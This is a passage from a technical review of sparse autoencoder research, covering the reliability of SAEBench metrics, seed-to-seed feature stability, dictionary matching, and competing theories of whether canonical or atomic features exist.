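where $t_{2S-2}$ is the value for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (The audit's text has $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which do not follow from its own formula and would let too many chance differences through.) With three runs of each SAE, the TPP threshold drops to 0.048, and a gap of 0.056 would count.

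These thresholds don't carry over safely to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more, one each from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. He says the noise varies by up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain larger differences. For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation was 0.003 on the Llama SAE and 0.025 on the second Gemma SAE. Anyone working with a different model should measure $s$ again.

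The formula also assumes that the two SAEs are scored with independent seeds. If they share a seed, they are scored on the same sampled texts, so some of the noise may cancel and the threshold may be too strict. The audit does not measure the size of this effect.

### Noise from retraining and from the set-up

Chanin scored the same finished SAE each time, so these results cover only scoring noise. That is enough for someone choosing between two SAEs to download, but a claim that one design is better than another must also account for variation between training runs, since training the same design again with a new seed gives a different SAE with a different score.

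Korznikov and colleagues report single-latent probing scores of 0.721 ± 0.026 for fully trained SAEs and 0.692 ± 0.014 for SAEs with a frozen decoder, over three training runs each. If these spreads are standard deviations, the scores of the fully trained SAEs varied about three times as much as the scoring noise in Chanin's table. Pooling the two spreads gives $s = 0.021$, and the threshold for three runs per design is 0.047. The gap of 0.029 is well below this. With the same gap and spread, the difference would count only with about six training runs per design.

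A change in the set-up can matter too, especially for autointerp. Chanin used the same procedure every time, whereas van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They tested about 250 latents at a time on Pythia-160M and another open model, Apertus-8B. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

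$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

ICC values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, the kind of test SAEBench uses, the ICC was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus when only the draw of examples changed. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. An SAE's average autointerp score can be repeatable even though the scores of its individual latents are not. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. This fits Chanin's result, because he averaged over 1,000 latents.

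Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices together account for more of the variation than SAE architecture does. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since it combines four sources of variation and compares them with architecture alone. It also concerns individual latents, and a small effect on each latent can still produce a clear difference in the average. On Pythia, Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation scores, which would be about five times the standard error with 250 latents per SAE. But the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing, so the case for one architecture over the other depends on the test.

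A test can also be stable without being right. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable of their four tests and that fuzzing was unreliable under every change, but Paulo and Belrose had found that fuzzing agreed better with human judgments.

### Scores during training

In his second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, with a $k$ of 50 or 100, and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Most metrics rose steadily, but SCR and TPP often fell. With 50 or more latents ablated, TPP fell for all four SAEs. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the scores of the two BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At 20 latents, the setting Karvonen and colleagues used for their main charts, both scores fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens.

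*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* treats this as a clear failure because it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That claim is slightly too strong, because the analysis leaves out the untrained checkpoint and the first 100 million tokens of training, so it compares partly trained SAEs with fully trained ones. In a separate check, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics.

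Not every good property has to improve with training. The training objective rewards absorption, and an SAE that has split or absorbed a concept would be worse at holding it in ten latents. A falling SCR score might therefore reflect a real decline in that one property. But a researcher cannot use SCR to measure overall quality, because choosing SAEs by their SCR scores would favour stopping training early.

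These findings also weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which rests partly on their high SCR and TPP scores. Karvonen and colleagues cited SCR as one of the metrics that separated architectures most clearly. In Chanin's test, SCR separated Matryoshka from BatchTopK SAEs fairly well at low settings. But with a $k$ of 50 and 10 latents ablated, the Matryoshka score barely changed during training while the BatchTopK score fell, so at least part of the gap came from that fall.

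To compare metrics, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs by the typical jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 2.6 for RAVEL's final score. Autointerp's ratio was only 1.8, despite its low scoring noise, because the SAEs' scores were so close together.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Those four SAEs were deliberately very different. Designers more often compare variants of one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they used at each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds for 300 million tokens, then split the variation in each metric into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

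| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, final score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, top 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Some of the checkpoint variation is real improvement during training. Chanin simulated the experiment 5,000 times with pure noise to find out how large the variant share could get by chance. Fewer than one simulation in a thousand gave a share above 20%, so he used 20% as the cut-off. Only 7 of 34 metrics passed: four measures of reconstruction and live latents, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's final score.

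Ordinary sparse probing with one latent did worst of the metrics in the table, and nearly three quarters of its variation came from the training seed. The variant that scored best on it was different for each of the three seeds. The newer sae-probes uses far more datasets and tunes its probes by cross-validation, which probably explains most of its advantage.

The metrics also gave less consistent rankings when the SAEs were similar. When Chanin ranked the four very different SAEs by each metric, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, or almost no agreement. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, although both belong to the same evaluation. Even the more reliable metrics gave conflicting results. One nested dictionary per step did better on mean squared error on all three seeds, but two did better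 on sae-probes with five latents.

The metrics may have failed to separate the four variants partly because the variants are about equally good. A single run of most SAEBench metrics can't justify choosing one of them, but nobody knows their true quality, so a better metric might not separate them either.

### Checking the metrics against known features

A metric could give steady scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin's third test checked whether SAEs with better scores had also recovered the true features better, as measured by MCC. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with five architectures at seven L0 values, and built a perfect SAE by hand from the true features. He then made synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR to score them. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this test could not cover them.

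| Metric and setting | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| TPP, top 10 latents | −0.03 |
| TPP, top 500 latents | 0.60 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC, the score for recovered directions, reasonably well. The correlation was weak when the probing task concerned a feature too rare for the SAE to have learned, as it should be. However, sparse probing scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy could barely distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. Sparse probing also tracked F1, the score for when latents fire, much less well. Chanin accepts a metric if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is a lenient standard.

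TPP at its standard setting had no relation to MCC. SCR looks acceptable when it ablates 10 latents, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent per feature, so ablating ten would also remove nine other features, some of which might carry information the probe is supposed to keep. This would also explain why better SAEs scored worse when SCR ablated 500 latents.

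Chanin then changed how often the synthetic features fire and how much their strengths vary. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across these versions, although each version had only five trained SAEs and one seed. TPP's correlations were higher than on the original, at 0.65 to 0.77, but they were calculated with the perfect SAE and deliberately broken ones included, which are easier to rank. The synthetic evidence against TPP is therefore less consistent than the headline result suggests.

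SCR and TPP can detect a broken decoder, which some of the steadier metrics miss. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The score on sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and the autointerp score at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Dropping SCR and TPP, as the audit recommends, would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that can detect this fault.

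### Limits of the audit and reactions to it

The training results all come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The four very different SAEs had one training seed each, and each Matryoshka variant had three, the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The Matryoshka runs were also short and may not have converged. Chanin also helped to create SynthSAEBench, and other metrics might do better on other synthetic data. The advice against SCR and TPP is still fairly well supported, because each has problems in more than one of the tests.

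Before the audit, Karvonen and colleagues had acknowledged that some metrics were noisy because they used few concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had called benchmarks on language models often too noisy to separate architectures. SAEBench's maintainers do not seem to have replied publicly to the audit. Their software page for SAE Bench version 0.6.0, which predates it, lists both SCR and TPP, so running the full suite in that version produces both scores. The maintainers also advise there that the batch size be kept constant, since it can slightly change some results. The effect on SCR was larger in Chanin's synthetic test, where raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the score's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54.

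### A procedure for comparing two SAEs

1. **Decide what the claim is about.** A claim about two particular SAEs requires repeated scoring. A claim about two designs requires several trained SAEs of each.
2. **Choose the main metric and its settings in advance.** The threshold lets through one chance difference in twenty. If two equally good SAEs are compared on ten independent metrics, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a false winner.
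3. **Use metrics that cover both halves of the SAE.** A reasonable set is explained variance, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's final score. SAEBench's RAVEL data suit only Gemma-2-2B, so on other models a researcher needs some other test of the decoder. Autointerp is a useful addition if the texts, prompts and models are identical for both SAEs. SCR, TPP and RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores should not decide the comparison.
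4. **Match everything else.** Both SAEs should have the same layer, width, training data and batch size in the evaluation, and the comparison should cover several L0 values.
5. **Score each SAE five times with independent seeds.** Count a gap only if it exceeds $1.46s$, where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation from these runs. By the maintainers' timings for a smaller SAE on one consumer graphics card, the ten runs would take about 5 hours for sae-probes and 15 for RAVEL, including set-up.
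6. **For a claim about designs, train each one at least three times.** Use the standard deviation between the trained SAEs as $s$, with a threshold of $2.27s$ for three runs or $1.46s$ for five. This spread already includes scoring noise. Small gaps may need more runs, as in the example from Korznikov and colleagues.
7. **Report the individual scores.** Readers also need the number of training and scoring seeds, the standard deviation, the threshold, the L0 and the evaluation settings. If the gap is below the threshold, the accurate conclusion is that the comparison could not separate the SAEs. They may still differ by less than it could detect.

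## Whether retraining finds the same features

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed changes its latents as well as its scores. If a latent for deception appears in one run and has no counterpart in the next, an auditor can't easily tell whether it reflects something in the model or just the SAE's random starting weights. Researchers check whether latents recur across runs by comparing the dictionaries directly.

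### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 4,000 in another. To match them, researchers compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one SAE and each in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, does this without trying all $n!$ possible pairings of $n$ latents.

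Suppose dictionary A has three latents, and two more training runs produce dictionaries B and C. The cosine similarities are:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| a3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The best pairing of A with B is a1–b2, a2–b1 and a3–b3, with similarities of 0.68, 0.75 and 0.66. It excludes a1–b1, which has a similarity of 0.80, because that match would leave a2 with a similarity of at most 0.20. The best pairing of A with C is a1–c1, a2–c2 and a3–c3, with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10.

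Researchers then report either the mean similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7:

| | Mean similarity | Pairs at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 1 of 3 |
| A and C | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |

B is closer to A by the mean, which gives partial weight to near misses, but C is closer by the share, which counts 0.68 and 0.10 equally as misses. C has close matches for two of A's latents and no match for the third, whereas B has rough matches for all three. Reporting both numbers, or the whole distribution, shows this difference.

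The mean is the MCC from the synthetic tests, with a second learned dictionary in place of the true features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call it the pairwise MCC, or PW-MCC, in *Position*.

Some studies skip the pairing and compare each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. In the example, a1 and a2 would both choose b1, giving B two matches instead of one. The choice of method rarely matters in real dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

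Two unrelated dictionaries would have a mean similarity above zero, because the pairing picks the best of many chance similarities. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the mean would be about 0.15. Chance similarities are much less likely to reach the 0.7 threshold. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair reached 0.7. But the threshold still accepts pairs of directions 45 degrees apart.

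### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the SAEs' encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

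Adding more runs only slowly reduced the number of latents unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another run fired on characters embedded in longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a latent with a good description may still not recur.

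Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated for every latent $i$ in one SAE the share of the other 95 that contained a close match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(d_i, d^{(k)}_j\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. Most latents were close to one extreme or the other, and the average was about 0.75. The shares varied with the architecture:

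| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed worst. Raising $k$ in TopK SAEs improved reconstruction but reduced stability, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. Longer training improved stability up to a point, and in the main TopK setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

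Song and colleagues reached the opposite ranking of TopK and ReLU. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, at about 0.80 for TopK. ReLU's mean was lower, partly because many of its latents rarely fired and had poor matches. They also chose the settings for each architecture that gave the highest PW-MCC. Nobody has compared the architectures under the same settings and summary statistic, so a claim that one is more stable should state both.

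These studies keep the order of the training data fixed. Features may recur less often if runs also shuffle the data, as Lim and colleagues say of their own runs.

### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used the strict test from Paulo and Belrose, and also reported how often the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner, however low the similarity. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

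| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Similarity also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. For the BatchTopK SAEs, loss recovered was only modestly below the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. A ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents reached 0.993 at 5 million tokens and 0.995 at 500 million, though a high score is unsurprising with over 1,200 latents active per token. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have a dictionary whose latents were still changing.

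Ghosh and colleagues do not report how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds match each other, so it is unclear how far 29% is from the highest figure one could expect. The high agreement on partners is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from both runs starting with the same random weights. In two of their three example pairs, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs. Index numbers are arbitrary, so this would be an unlikely coincidence if the runs had started from different weights.

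The paper also proves that a smaller random sample leads to the same dictionary as the full data once both are large enough. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. Researchers dispute the second assumption, called identifiability.

### Changing the width

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents from one to another, which they call stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the squared error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, which the stitched SAE now counts twice, and they call the added latent a reconstruction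 latent.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the team used similarity as a shortcut. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error, and the others usually raised it. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE on GPT-2 small, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of these fired on "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On text where it fired, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

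Different seeds alone probably do not explain the new latents in the stitching study. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier reports that small ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents across seeds, and the stitching study used SAEs of this kind.

Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller SAE. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues could move step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Each step lowered the error on average.

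### What the unstable latents have in common

The latents that fail to recur contribute little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of these unstable latents and, separately, of stable ones. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those fire less often, but this still barely changed explained variance and affected the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their descriptions alone 88% of the time.

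An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe the whole plane, so if several features lie in the same plane, different runs may learn different directions within it. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces spanned by the unstable latents in different runs. The main directions of that space in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs, although the individual latents did not match.

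A synthetic test produced the same pattern. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the synthetic test, because the shared space is large. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents effectively fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. A space that large would contain much of any random direction. They caution that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

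Stable latents can be reused to build new SAEs. The team pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, and kept those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. However, the method requires several training runs. The further training also made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that the unstable directions do help with reconstruction.

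Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur in other runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each value of $k$. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at a $k$ of 64, but only 3% were at a $k$ of 256. Most latents at the higher $k$ rarely or never fired, which explains only part of the drop, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable.

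The best single predictor of a latent's stability was its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At a $k$ of 64, this measure separated stable from unstable latents with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent fires. Combining six such statistics raised the AUC to 0.869. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M had an AUC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M, almost as good as the 0.852 of a classifier fitted on Pythia-160M itself.

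Lim and colleagues had not expected latents in crowded regions to recur more often than isolated ones. An isolated direction should be easy to find again, while a crowded region seems to leave room for different choices. Crowded latents might recur only because a retrained SAE is bound to have some direction nearby, so the team compared when matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the next-best match, so the runs had found the same latent rather than a neighbour. Crowded regions may correspond to concepts important enough that every run devotes many latents to them.

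In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that decoder directions overlap when several latents contain part of the same feature. Some crowded latents might therefore be mixtures of features that training produces every time. Lim and colleagues' test can't rule this out, because it checks whether latents recur, and these mixtures would recur too.

### The case for consistency as a standard score

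Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. A finding about a latent is hard to replicate if the latent disappears on retraining, and if descriptions can't carry over, every new SAE needs new ones. Steering and unlearning also assume that a latent is a well-defined thing to amplify or suppress. Outsiders can't inspect the private data a company uses to train an SAE, but they would have some reason to trust latents that recur across runs.

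Song and colleagues' results support using decoder similarity as a measure of shared meaning. They matched latents from two TopK SAEs, described each one automatically, and had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder similarity of about 0.1 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. Common latents also matched better than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 27,000 times per million tokens and 0.51 for those that fired at most about twice. An average over the whole dictionary can therefore be high even when rare latents, which may matter most to an auditor, are unreliable. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting consistency by frequency.

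Consistency can also expose SAEs trained on a random model, as the earlier control with GPT-2 showed.

Song and colleagues reply to four objections. Some researchers think full consistency is impossible, and they answer that 0.80 is already high and that partial stability is still worth measuring. Some think latents from a single training run are good enough, which they accept for exploration but not for safety claims. Others would rather study larger mechanisms inside the model, but they reply that descriptions of these mechanisms are built from latents and are unreliable if the latents are. Finally, some expect methods to become more consistent without special effort, while Song and colleagues think a standard score would speed this up.

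They also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. If a dictionary never produces the same activation from two different sets of $k$ latents, and the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly, then enough suitable data determine the dictionary, apart from the order and length of its directions. Their theorem uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations for a dictionary of $n$ latents. That is 940,800 activations for their smallest synthetic test, which had 16 latents and a $k$ of 3, though TopK did well there with only 50,000. For 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 32, it is about $10^{200}$. This many activations is enough, but fewer may also be. The theorem therefore shows that the data can determine a unique dictionary in principle, but not that real training data do.

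### The argument against a unique set

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided into smaller parts). They argue that no width gives an SAE all three properties. They used stitching to show that smaller SAEs are incomplete. To show that the latents of larger SAEs are not atomic, they trained an SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" to reconstruct another SAE's 49,152 decoder directions.

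This meta-SAE broke many latents into recognisable parts. A latent for Albert Einstein became a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. For 1,000 latents, the team gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs, which suggests that the latents of large SAEs are partly combinations of those in smaller ones.

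The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape has six latents, and two of them are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, and only one is active. The second is sparser, so training favours it if the dictionary can have that many latents, even though the model has only six features.

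The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these decompositions leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Two atomic features could also have similar directions because their meanings are related, and a meta-SAE would then find a common part that the model never uses separately. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several SAE widths and keeping the one that works best for the task.

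### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set may exist after all. They start from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions and at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. The directions must also be spread out enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same result. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms.

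Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents can describe every representation exactly only if it requires at least $2K$ active latents on some text. Any exact dictionary with $M$ latents and at most $K$ active consists of the same atoms, possibly in a different order.

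The example of colours and shapes contradicts this only if blue and square always occur with the same relative strength. In that case, nine latents can represent the data with one active at a time instead of two. If a token can be strongly blue and weakly square, a single "blue square" direction no longer fits, and the six separate features work better. The dispute therefore depends partly on how freely feature strengths vary in real models, which neither paper measures.

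A real SAE has far fewer latents than a model has atoms. The theory's recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all but the $m$ most common atoms. A near-optimal SAE with $m$ latents and the right sparsity will approximately recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so wider SAEs recover more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the width only doubles the guaranteed number. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations.

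The team tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. The team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

**Many latents in a small SAE should recur in every larger one.** In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When latents were compared by when they fire, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

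**SAEs trained on different data should share latents.** SAEs trained on five datasets, including one made from Wikipedia material and one without it, shared 26% to 59% of their directions, depending on the pair. For comparison, directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those along which data vary most, had a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similar data alone cannot explain the SAE result.

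**Large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features.** In tests on word prefixes, geography and biological species, detection was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. The smallest SAE had one latent that fired on nearly all words starting with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the broad "a" latent caught only 24% of words starting with "ab", because a separate "ab" latent had taken over. At the largest width, the broad latent caught 95% of the "ab" words, and there was also an "ab" latent.

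Peng and colleagues attribute the dip in the middle to "molecules", latents that combine several atoms because the SAE has too few latents, or too few active at once, to keep them apart. For example, one latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these. The dip for "a" disappeared when the team let smaller SAEs use more latents per text, so excessive sparsity may be the main cause.

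### Which findings the two sides read differently

| Finding | Read against a unique set | Read in favour of one |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds share only some latents | The decomposition depends on where training starts | Each run recovers the common atoms and differs on rare ones |
| Wider SAEs contain new latents | No width is complete | Wider SAEs reach further down the same list |
| Broad latents split as width grows | The right level of detail depends on the task | Splitting is a middle stage, and the broad latents return |
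| Large latents break into readable parts | Latents are not atomic | These latents are molecules from an SAE that is too narrow or too sparse |

About 70% of latents persisted across a 32-fold increase in width, which is hard to explain if the choice of dictionary is arbitrary. Their persistence also fits the evidence that a low L0 causes mixtures, since the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied had an L0 of 35 to 44. But the roughly 3,000 persistent directions are only 2% of the largest dictionary, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the other 98% would recur.

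Other findings fit the theory less well. If the atoms that SAEs recover are the common ones, how often a latent fires should be a good predictor of whether it recurs. Lim and colleagues found it a poor one, and Paulo and Belrose found many frequent latents that did not recur. Raising $k$ should also increase stability until $k$ reaches the true $K$, but stability in GPT-2 fell steadily as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. This is consistent with the theory if the true $K$ is lower than that, but nobody knows its value. The constant $C$ is also unknown, so the theory predicts that many latents will persist but not how many, and almost any substantial overlap would count as support.

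General and specific features raise a further difficulty, which the paper acknowledges. If $z_2$ is active only when $z_1$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 = (z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1)$$

Both sides use the same number of features, and these fire on the same texts, but the direction of the specific feature differs. So even if the theory is right, it determines when such features fire but not all of their directions. Such pairs are common in language, so someone comparing decoder directions could conclude that features are unstable when two runs had found the same ones.

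The positive results also come only from embedding models, whereas most SAEs read the residual stream one token at a time. Peng and colleagues describe testing residual streams as a natural next step. The theory shows that a unique set of features is compatible with much of the observed instability, but there is little evidence so far that language models have one.

### Stability without correctness

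A method can be perfectly stable and still return the wrong dictionary. PCA has no random seed, so it gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, even when the true features lie in other directions. An SAE would also reach the maximum PW-MCC of 1 if its decoder were frozen at the same random directions in every run.

Ordinary training can have this effect too. In the earlier "short" example, the true features are $f_1$ and $f_2$, but the directions $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ score better on the training objective. If every run finds that solution, PW-MCC is 1, while the MCC against the true features is $(1+0.71)/2$, or about 0.85. A threshold of 0.7 would hide the error completely, because the second direction's similarity to $f_2$ is 0.707. Running more seeds would not reveal the error either, because they would all agree.

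Shared starting weights can make a method look more stable than it is. Archetypal SAEs use examples from the data to restrict the dictionary, and their designers reported much better stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say in *Aligned Training* that, in separate work, they traced this improvement to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all began from the same seed, so matches between its layers are not independent discoveries.

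Brzozowski and Chung propose improving stability by requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which gives training less freedom to reach different solutions. On Gemma-2-2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike and improved reconstruction. But a constraint can make runs agree without bringing them closer to the model's features, so this method also needs a separate test of correctness.

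A dictionary can also be nearly correct and still look unstable. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with only 80 features. The average similarity between the true features and their best matches was 0.95, but PW-MCC was 0.77 because the spare latents differed between runs. When a latent differs between two runs, researchers should check whether either SAE has spare or duplicate latents before concluding that the feature is missing from one of them.

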